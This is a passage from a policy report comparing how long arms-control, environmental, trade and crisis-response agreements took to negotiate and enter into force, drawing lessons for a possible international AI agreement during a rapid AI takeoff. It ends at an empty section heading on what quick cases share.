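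The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has never had an inspection system. Negotiators avoided years of argument by leaving one out, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty. Governments later tried to add a verification protocol but failed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and defensive research. These disputes were harder to resolve because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

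SALT II, a further agreement on long-range weapons, was never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in June 1979 after more than six years of talks. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration. The American and Russian presidents signed START II in 1993, but it never took effect either.

Arms-control agreements without inspections are common. Wan and colleagues classified 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a procedure for raising concerns. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are fairly loose. For example, it lists the SALT agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, although they relied on each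 side's own satellites. Verification makes a treaty harder to negotiate, but Bennett concluded that it also makes the treaty more effective if governments finish it.

Any average of treaty durations also leaves out talks that produced no treaty. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact started negotiating over troop levels in Europe in the 1970s and were still deadlocked in the mid-1980s. They then agreed on a new mandate and concluded a treaty on conventional forces in 1990, only a few years after the new mandate but more than 15 years after the original talks began. US and Russian working groups met in 2020, when Sokov says they came close to success, and again in the winter of 2021–22. After Russia attacked Ukraine, the United States decided not to resume the second set of talks. It changed its mind in 2023, but Russia refused.

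## How long did environmental treaties take?

Seven major environmental treaties took between 39 months and ten years to go from a negotiating mandate to entry into force, so none would have fit into a 36-month takeoff. The quickest was the 1992 UN climate convention, which set no binding limit on any country's emissions.

Brackets show the time since the previous column, to the nearest month. Because of rounding, one total differs by a month from the sum of its parts.

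| Treaty and subject | Mandate | Adoption | Entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone layer, general duties) | May 1981 | March 1985 (3 years 10 months) | September 1988 (3 years 6 months) | 7 years 4 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer, binding limits) | May 1985 | September 1987 (2 years 4 months) | January 1989 (1 year 4 months) | 3 years 7 months |
| UN climate convention | December 1990 | May 1992 (1 year 5 months) | March 1994 (1 year 10 months) | 3 years 3 months |
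| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | April 1995 | December 1997 (2 years 8 months) | February 2005 (7 years 2 months) | 9 years 10 months |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | December 2011 | December 2015 (4 years) | November 2016 (11 months) | 4 years 11 months |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | February 2009 | October 2013 (4 years 8 months) | August 2017 (3 years 10 months) | 8 years 6 months |
| High Seas Treaty (marine life outside national waters) | December 2017 | June 2023 (5 years 6 months) | January 2026 (2 years 7 months) | 8 years 1 month |
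| Plastics treaty | March 2022 | No agreed text | Not in force | Unfinished after 4 years 9 months (December 2026) |

The seven finished treaties took a median of 3 years 10 months from mandate to adoption and 2 years 7 months from adoption to entry into force. The arms-control treaties took a median of only 10 months from signature to entry into force. One likely reason is that several of them needed two or three ratifications, while the seven environmental treaties needed between 11 and 60.

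Some of the totals would be much longer with an earlier starting point. The table's total for the High Seas Treaty starts at the UN General Assembly's decision to call a treaty conference, but IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* reports nearly two decades of talks before adoption. The Paris Agreement followed an earlier round of negotiations, which began in 2007 and failed to produce a treaty in Copenhagen in 2009.

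The High Seas Treaty also shows that signatures can be a poor guide to how quickly states ratify. It needed any 60 ratifications, with no economic threshold. Palau ratified first, in January 2024, and the 60th ratification came on 19 September 2025, by which time 145 states had signed. The treaty then had a 120-day waiting period before it took effect.

### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

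In June 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1981 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began work on a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves binding rules for later agreements, usually called protocols.

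Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It encouraged research, monitoring and information sharing, but according to Türkiye's Directorate of Climate Change (*Vienna Convention*), it contained no legally binding controls or targets. At the time, scientists had just found severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible.

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer 2012* (2012) reports that work on binding limits began two months after the convention, when UNEP's governing council asked for a protocol on CFCs by 1987. The negotiators met that deadline. UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, helped by holding informal meetings where key delegates could speak in a personal capacity and explore how far they could compromise.

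The protocol of September 1987 was modest. It covered eight chemicals, required a 50% cut in CFCs and only froze the use of halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals. It could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force by then, which happened only on 22 September 1988, 101 days before the protocol. If governments had ratified the convention a little more slowly, they would have delayed the binding limits too.

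The first limit, a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, applied from July 1989. The protocol was not yet in force in 1988, the year UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* gives for the first controls. Governments took about eight years from the 1981 mandate to reach a freeze, and another six and a half to end most CFC use in developed countries.

### How can parties tighten the limits without ratifying again?

The protocol's most unusual feature is its adjustment procedure. When governments ratify the protocol, they agree in advance that later decisions can bind them. The consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the steps:

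1. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
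4. The UN, as depositary, notifies the parties. The adjustment binds all of them six months later, unless the decision sets a different date.

An adjustment can change controls only on substances the protocol already covers. Adding a new substance normally requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties adopted both kinds of change in London in June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to a treaty compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. The amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records. Later adjustments took about as long as the first. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives the date the 1992 adjustments took effect, and the UN's official notice, *Montreal Protocol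 on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), gives the date for those of 1995.

| Meeting | Adjustment, adoption to entry into force | Amendment, adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months |
| Vienna, December 1995 | 8 months | None adopted |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None adopted | 27 months |
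| Quito, November 2018 | 7 months | None adopted |

The parties used this procedure to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. According to UNEP, as of 2012 they had adopted every decision by consensus and never needed the voting rule. The option of a vote may still have discouraged governments from holding out.

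Even this procedure is slow compared with the shorter modeled takeoffs. A proposal requires six months' notice before adoption and about eight more months to enter into force, so it takes around 14 months to become binding. If governments had already ratified the treaty, that would fit into an 18-month takeoff but not a 12-month one. Drafters of another treaty could choose much shorter notice periods.

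Checking compliance takes even longer. Each party reports its own production and trade, up to nine months after the year ends. If a country broke its limit in January, it would not have to report the figures until September of the following year.

### Why did the Montreal Protocol get so much support?

Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Manufacturers at first opposed any controls until the link to ozone loss was proven. In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group announced they would support global limits, a change whose importance UNEP says "cannot be overstated". Because production was concentrated, ratification by a few countries could also cover most of it.

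Substitutes made the limits affordable. Several countries banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in the late 1970s. For other uses, the treaty came before good alternatives were widely available, and companies then developed them faster than governments had expected. In 1987 governments thought halons so essential that they would agree only to a freeze, but in 1992 they agreed that developed countries would phase them out by 1994. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, but it is harder to see what an AI company would sell in place of its most capable models.

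Trade measures gave countries a reason to join. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from states outside the protocol, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those states. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing customers and suppliers. The parties could exempt an outsider that complied fully and supplied data to prove it. UNEP says nobody ever had to enforce these sanctions, and it credits them with helping the protocol reach universal membership.

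The threat of lost trade may not have been enough to get developing countries to join. Two years after the protocol's adoption, fewer than 10 of more than 140 had ratified it, even though it gave them a ten-year grace period. The trade bans had not yet begun, however. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay these countries' extra costs of switching, with about $240 million for its first three years. The fund and the trade bans began at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

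### Why did Kyoto take seven years and Paris eleven months?

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia could block it, because the remaining industrialised countries had produced only about 47%. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

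Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. It must submit the target, report on progress and put forward a new one every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet its target. This made the agreement much easier to accept, and President Obama could join without asking the Senate for a two-thirds vote.

The Paris threshold was also easier to meet. It required 55 parties with at least 55% of global emissions, and every country's emissions counted. China and the United States, with about 20% and 18%, joined at the same time in September 2016. Without them, the remaining countries still had 62%, so no single country could have blocked the agreement. Governments also wanted to finish before the US presidential election, and the agreement took effect four days before it.

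The difference in thresholds explains only part of the gap. Kyoto's 55th party joined in May 2002, so without the emissions condition it would have taken effect that August, 4 years and 8 months after adoption, which is still about five times as long as Paris took. Binding targets seem to have mattered more, because governments had to know what compliance would cost before they ratified, and negotiators did not finish Kyoto's detailed rules until late 2001.

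The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly partly because it required less of governments, which set their own emissions targets. The United States has since left the agreement twice, in 2020 and 2026. If governments negotiated an AI agreement in the same way, each could set its own limits on AI development. The agreement might then enter into force within a year without restricting the work that most worried other governments.

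### The plastics talks

The UN Environment Assembly launched negotiations on a plastics treaty in March 2022. They were meant to take two years, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). The August 2025 session in Geneva ended without an agreed text, and the chair later resigned. According to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, governments met for one day in February 2026 to elect officers and did not negotiate on substance.

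The new chair, Julio Cordano, has since relied on informal meetings. Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) describes four days of them in Bangkok in September. Countries still disagree mainly about what the treaty should cover. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* (5 December 2026) reports that about 100 countries want it to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. Cordano's latest paper includes optional wording that would leave production out.

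Formal negotiations are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027, about 19 months after the last formal session on substance. That gap is longer than the 18-month takeoff scenario.

### Does it save time to start with a framework?

People often conclude from the ozone treaties that governments should agree on a framework first and add binding rules later. Mercury is a useful comparison because governments put binding rules in their first treaty on it.

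| Subject | Approach | Mandate to first adopted treaty | Mandate to entry into force of binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Framework, then protocol | 3 years 10 months | 7 years 7 months |
| Climate | Framework, then protocol | 1 year 5 months | 14 years 2 months |
| Mercury | Single treaty | 4 years 8 months | 8 years 6 months |

Governments agreed on a first text sooner for ozone and climate, which both began with a framework treaty, than for mercury. But binding limits took only about a year less for ozone-depleting chemicals than for mercury, and more than five years longer for climate. Kyoto's emission targets did not apply until 2008, about 17 years after the original mandate. Three subjects are too few to establish a rule, and climate is harder than the others because fossil fuels matter so much more to the economy. Still, these cases give little reason to think that starting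 with a framework leads to binding limits sooner.

Frameworks have a clearer advantage when governments need to update the rules, but only if the treaty lets them do so without ratifying the changes. The Montreal adjustments took effect in seven to ten months. Kyoto had no equivalent procedure for setting new targets, so governments had to ratify the second set, which they adopted in December 2012 as the Doha Amendment. Those targets covered 2013 to 2020, but the amendment did not enter into force until 31 December 2020.

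Governments can also struggle to agree on a framework if they suspect that binding rules will never follow. In the plastics talks, the European Union has said it cannot accept a treaty that covers only waste, though such a treaty might be easier to finish.

An AI framework would help most if governments adopted it before a takeoff began and if it included a quick way to set and tighten limits. If they started negotiating during the takeoff, they would have little time left to set limits. The climate convention, the fastest of the seven treaties to reach an adopted text, took 17 months, which would be almost all of an 18-month takeoff.

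## What makes some negotiations faster than others?

India and Sri Lanka negotiated a trade agreement in 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took almost 14 years. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) covers 198 trade negotiations since 1990, including these two, with a median length of about 21 months. Most statistical research on the speed of negotiations is about trade, because governments have made hundreds of trade agreements. Studies fairly consistently find that larger groups take longer, but estimates of how much longer vary widely.

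### Do more parties mean slower talks?

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months. They then fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that unfinished talks will conclude at a given moment:

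chance at time *t* = baseline chance at time *t* × e^(sum of each factor × its coefficient)

Doubling the number of countries cut the chance of concluding by about 36% (the coefficient on the logarithm of the number of countries was −0.642). The chance was also about half as high if the countries came from more than one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. Neither population nor exports between the partners made a measurable difference.

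Moser and Rose also list the rounds of global trade talks, which have grown longer as more countries have taken part.

| Round | Started | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
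| Doha | 2001 | 153 | Unfinished after 123 |

The early rounds fit the pattern less well. The 38 countries at Torquay finished in 7 months, while a later round with 26 countries took 22 months. The agenda also grew from tariffs to subjects such as services and patents, so the table does not show how much of the difference in length was due to the number of countries and how much to the agenda.

Lechner and Wüthrich also found that each extra country added only about 2% to the expected length of the talks. The next table uses the coefficients from both studies to compare larger groups with two-party talks.

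| Number of countries | Chance of concluding at a given moment (Moser and Rose) | Expected length of talks (Lechner and Wüthrich) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% lower | 2% longer |
| 5 | 44% lower | 7% longer |
| 10 | 64% lower | 19% longer |
| 50 | 87% lower | 2.9 times as long |

If the chance of concluding were constant over time, a 64% lower chance would make talks nearly three times as long. The two studies therefore differ on whether going from two countries to ten adds a lot of time or only a little. Part of the difference arises because Moser and Rose assume that every doubling of the group has the same effect, while Lechner and Wüthrich assume that every additional country does.

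Both studies include only talks that ended in an agreement. If large groups are also more likely to fail, the figures understate the disadvantage of including more countries.

Häge, in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, used a simulation to explore why larger groups are slower. His negotiators want to belong to a coalition large enough to block a decision, but they dislike moving away from their preferred policy. In each round, a negotiator outside a blocking coalition considers the nearest coalition at least as large as its own, and joins it with probability

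max(risk of being outvoted, min(impatience, closeness of the coalition's position))

where every term lies between 0 and 1. In one run, a negotiator had an impatience of 0.73, but the closeness of the nearest suitable coalition was only 0.09, so it would normally have stayed where it was. By then the other negotiators almost had enough votes to decide without it. The risk of being outvoted had reached 1, and the negotiator moved immediately.

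Häge simulated negotiations among 6 to 30 states. The length of the talks rose almost linearly with the number of states, because a larger group needs a larger coalition to block a decision. Impatience shortened the talks considerably. The distance between the negotiators' starting positions made little difference, although Häge notes that studies of real EU decisions have found that it matters. His model assumes majority voting and leaves out cases where a blocking group would prefer no agreement. Both assumptions limit how far his results apply to arms control.

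### What else makes talks longer?

Lechner and Wüthrich measured starting positions by checking which of 152 possible provisions each country had accepted in earlier trade agreements. Countries with similar records were more likely to begin talks, but their talks were not significantly shorter. When they later revised their models, they found that countries with less similar records had longer talks, so the result seems to depend on how they set up the analysis.

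Experience appears to matter more. Negotiations took an estimated 64% or so longer if at least one country was negotiating its first trade agreement. This is consistent with the speed of New START, which could reuse much of START I. An AI treaty with inspections would be the first of its kind for every party.

Agreements that go further beyond existing trade rules also take longer to negotiate and ratify, according to *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders, 2015). Lechner and Wüthrich found that democracies normally reached trade deals faster than other governments, but this advantage disappeared once a deal required countries to go beyond their earlier commitments on about 19% of the provisions. Talks tended to be shorter when deals included escape clauses, which let a country suspend some of its obligations, but longer when there were strict conditions on using those clauses.

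Governments may also bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models cooperation as a period of bargaining, after which the parties have to keep the deal. Parties that care a lot about the future have more reason to comply, because they would lose later cooperation by cheating. But they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, because those terms will apply for a long time.

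*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested this idea on a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. Agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements and those with an end date. Some of the difference may arise because governments choose end dates for matters that are easier to settle anyway. Still, during a takeoff, governments could probably agree on a six-month pause faster than on a permanent limit. But they would have to negotiate again every six months, and any of them could refuse to renew.

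### Why does consensus slow talks down?

A consensus rule gives every state a veto, and even a government that wants an agreement can use its veto to demand better terms.

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its model, three or more players divide a fixed benefit, which loses value to them the longer they take to agree. Before each round, every player can commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen share, as a politician might by promising voters not to accept less. These commitments sometimes fail, which leaves the player free to accept a lower offer.

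Under a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which all the players make extreme demands and hope that the others' commitments will fail. The players can agree without delay only if commitments are likely enough to hold. The required likelihood rises with the number of players, so delay gets worse as the group grows.

The delay disappears if an agreement needs the consent of all but one player. The proposer can then leave out the player with the highest demand, so each player has a reason to ask for less. In the model, this rule works as well as a simple majority.

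This result applies less well to treaties. Majority voting can produce a text sooner, but a government that loses the vote can refuse to join.

If one state is blocking consensus, the others can take the proposal to a body that decides by majority, as supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did. They can also organise their own conference and invite only governments that already accept its aim.

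### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the best-known example of governments setting up their own forum. Governments had previously discussed these mines under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, which made decisions by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed to restrict how armies used the mines, but not to ban them.

Canada invited governments that supported a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. On 5 October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria wrote a draft, which governments discussed at several meetings over the following months. The final negotiations in Oslo took less than three weeks in September 1997.

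The rules in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt the text. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for mines in Korea, but the other governments would not accept them. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the treaty. Instead, it withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the text on 18 September without a vote.

In Ottawa, 122 governments signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December. It needed ratification by any 40 states, and the 40th ratified in September 1998. After a waiting period of more than five months, the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

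Governments adopted a text 11 months after Axworthy's challenge, signed it after 14 months and brought it into force after 29. That is faster than any of the seven environmental treaties in the previous section, and it would fit into a 36-month takeoff but not an 18-month one. The count leaves out several years of campaigning that had already won over many governments. The negotiators also saved time by not creating an inspectorate. Instead, governments report on their own mines, and the other parties can ask for clarification or send a fact-finding mission.

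The drawback was that major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Their absence also made it harder for some of the parties to stay. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

Supporters had good reason to go ahead without these powers. Landmines mostly harm people in the country where they are laid, so a country that clears its mines becomes safer even if others keep theirs. But only a few countries can develop the most capable AI systems, so a hundred other governments could quickly sign a treaty limiting them without reducing the danger much.

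### What delays ratification?

Changing forum does not speed up ratification, which depends on domestic politics. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, studied how long states took to join disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States were slower to join treaties with stronger obligations, but faster when the wording was precise or the treaty gave more authority to an outside body. Faster ratification may therefore make up for some of the time negotiators spend on definitions and inspections.

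Rivalries between states slowed ratification. The evidence that alliances sped it up was weak, although *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* cites earlier studies that found alliances with the United States or the Soviet Union encouraged states to ratify the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uppsala University, used a different measure, the share of signatories that had not ratified. Across a database of 128 arms-control agreements, it found no statistically significant relationship between this share and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. Agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller shares of unratified signatures, but the correlation was weak.

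This result does not contradict Onderco and Vignoli's, because the share of signatories that have not ratified a treaty does not measure how long ratification took. If every signatory ratified a treaty after 20 years, the share would be zero. The Outer Space Treaty has been in force since 1967, yet 27% of its signatories have not ratified it. The share for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is 100% only because governments designed it as a political agreement that needed no ratification. The analysis also came out of a two-day research event, and a lack of statistical significance does not prove that design has no effect.

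Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that domestic politics is the main obstacle. They base this on earlier research and individual cases because they could not test it with their own data. They point out that the longer a treaty waits for ratification, the more likely a change of government becomes. They also warn against applying their findings directly to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules.

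### What follows for agreements of different sizes?

An agreement between two countries has the fewest possible vetoes, but it can still be slow to negotiate, as the INF and START I treaties were. The United States and China could reach an AI agreement quickly if both governments wanted it and kept it simple, but a serious dispute about inspections could last longer than a three-year takeoff.

A small group makes sense if a two-party agreement would leave out countries that could defeat its purpose, for example by developing dangerous AI themselves or supplying the chips for it. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan took this approach to chip export controls. The trade studies disagree about how much time a few extra countries would add, so it would be safer to include only those the agreement needs.

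Governments seeking a universal agreement must choose between waiting for reluctant states and going ahead without them. They can partly avoid this choice by starting with a few countries. Three countries negotiated the 1963 test ban and then opened it to everyone else. An AI agreement could likewise take effect once the few essential countries had ratified it, and others could join later.

Trade research is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. Countries can usually keep trading under existing rules when trade talks fail, and breaches of a trade agreement are often visible in tariffs or published regulations. In security talks, a government may fear that a rival will cheat in secret and gain a lasting advantage.

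There is also some direct evidence that security talks work differently. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, built a database of 170 agreements because systematic information on how governments negotiate was so scarce. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, later analysed the negotiations behind 168 agreements, testing the number of parties among other factors. Her main finding was that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. It would therefore be risky to assume that a UN proposal would speed up an AI security agreement because such proposals had helped in other fields.

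Urgency also may not lead governments to agree quickly once a takeoff begins, even though talks in Häge's simulation are faster when negotiators are generally more impatient. A government that expected to win the race would have a reason to delay, while those behind it would want limits immediately.

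## How fast were hotlines and other agreements made after a crisis?

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took about ten months to set up a direct line between their capitals. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments took six months to bring a treaty on reporting such accidents into force. Either process would fit within a 12-month takeoff but not a four-month one. But both agreements covered only how governments exchange information, not what anyone could build.

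### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the missile crisis, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged letters through their embassies, which was slow. On 26 October, Nikita Khrushchev sent a letter that outlined a settlement. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) says that a messenger delivered it to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The copy of the telegram in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) notes that the White House received it at 9:15 p.m., 11 hours and 32 minutes after it reached the embassy. Embassy officials had to translate the letter first, but the telegram is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, so translation probably accounts for only about two hours of the delay.

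By the time the White House had written a reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Both leaders then turned to the news media because it was faster. On 28 October, Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy answered before he had the official text, according to the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

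People had suggested a direct line well before the crisis. A specialist blog's history, *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), reports that the economist Thomas Schelling proposed one in 1958 and that the magazine editor Jess Gorkin called for one in a 1960 open letter to both leaders. American officers and diplomats reportedly objected because they did not want the president talking to Moscow behind their backs.

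Both governments had also proposed better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union that July. According to the official US history published with the hotline agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the Soviet proposal was inseparable from the rest of the Soviet disarmament programme. Six weeks after the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures separately. The two sides then agreed on the hotline without waiting for general disarmament.

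| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of the crisis (28 October 1962) | US proposal (12 December 1962) | 45 |
| US proposal | Signature and entry into force (20 June 1963) | 190 |
| Signature and entry into force | First test messages (30 August 1963) | 71 |
| End of the crisis | First test messages | 306 |

If the count starts with the American draft treaty of April 1962, the line took 16 months.

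The hotline was never a telephone. It connected teleprinters, which are typewriters that send text over a wire. Written messages gave each side time to think, and engineers in 1963 could hardly encrypt speech well enough for leaders to use. The memorandum's annex set out what the two governments had to provide:

- a permanent telegraph circuit from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki
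- a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup
- four sets of teleprinters from each side for the other, so that each leader could write in his own language
- encryption machines, with a regular supply of secret key tapes

The backup was a sensible precaution, since a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer later cut the cable by accident.

Neither government wanted to reveal its secret encryption methods, so they used a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000. It combined the message with random data from a tape, and the receiver needed an identical tape to recover the text. Nobody can break this method if the tape is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital.

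The teleprinters handled about 66 words a minute. At that speed, Khrushchev's letter, which was 3,000 words long according to the blog, would have taken about 45 minutes to send, and Washington would still have had to translate it.

The two governments could install the line in 71 days because they leased circuits on existing cables and used machines already on the market. The American teleprinters went to Moscow in July on the plane carrying Averell Harriman, who was about to negotiate the 1963 test ban. The Soviet ones reached Washington on 20 August, ten days before the line opened.

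### Were later risk-reduction agreements as quick?

The two governments made several more agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war, but not in response to a single crisis, and most took longer. All became binding the day they were signed, so the table shows only how long governments took to sign them and then to set up any new equipment or offices.

| Agreement | First step | Signature | Working system |
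|---|---|---|---|
| Original hotline | December 1962 | June 1963 (6 months) | August 1963 (2 months) |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | April 1968 | May 1972 (4 years 1 month) | Nothing new needed |
| Nuclear accidents agreement | November 1969 | September 1971 (1 year 10 months) | Nothing new needed |
| Satellite hotline | November 1969 | September 1971 (1 year 10 months) | January 1978 (6 years 4 months) |
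| Fax machines for the hotline | May 1983 | July 1984 (1 year 2 months) | 1986 (about 2 years) |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | November 1985 | September 1987 (1 year 10 months) | Spring 1988 (about 6 months) |

The first step for the two 1971 agreements is the start of the SALT talks. The SALT delegations set up a working group for each agreement, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The accidents agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The hotline agreement added two satellite circuits.

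The satellite circuits show how much equipment can affect the total time. The United States opened a new ground station in Maryland in 1974, and the Soviet Union had to build an extra one because of severe winter weather. The circuits came into service after several years of testing, more than six years after the agreement took effect. Anyone citing the hotline as evidence that governments can act quickly should check whether the proposed system could also use existing equipment.

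The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of collisions and near misses between American and Soviet warships and aircraft. It required crews to keep a safe distance and banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in April 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The talks began in October 1971 and took less than eight months.

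The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were offices in Washington and Moscow that exchanged routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, while the hotline was reserved for the two leaders. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. The centres later also exchanged the notices required by the INF Treaty.

### How did governments respond to Chernobyl?

The fastest multilateral agreements followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not disclose the accident for nearly three days, and radioactive fallout spread across Europe. The IAEA organised negotiations on two treaties. The first, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, required governments to warn others, and the second covered emergency help.

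| Step | Date | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA board asks for drafts | 21 May 1986 | 25 |
| Experts start work | 21 July 1986 | 86 |
| Experts finish both texts | 15 August 1986 | 111 |
| Governments adopt both treaties | 26 September 1986 | 153 |
| Notification treaty enters into force | 27 October 1986 | 184 |
| Assistance treaty enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 306 |

Experts from 62 countries drafted both treaties in less than four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They had plenty of earlier work to draw on. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes a draft agreement on emergency assistance from the mid-1960s that governments eventually abandoned. Governments returned to the subject after the 1979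 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. They expected a binding treaty to take a long time, so the IAEA first wrote voluntary guidelines, published in 1984 and 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the Soviet Union had helped draft the guidelines on which the notification treaty was based.

The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states, and three gave it on the first day. It took effect after a 30-day wait, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It did not yet bind every country with reactors, and in the United States the Senate still had to approve it. But most countries with nuclear plants promised to follow it voluntarily in the meantime.

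The treaty was modest. A country has to report an accident only if radioactive material crosses, or may cross, a border and could affect safety in another country. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the day before the signing that some governments feared these conditions would give others an excuse for delay and secrecy. The treaty also left out accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report any likely to affect a neighbour. The Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred this and similar proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

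Rules on reactor safety took much longer. Blix said in September 1986 that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum standards. Governments adopted a convention on nuclear safety in 1994, eight years after the accident.

### What do the quick cases have in common?

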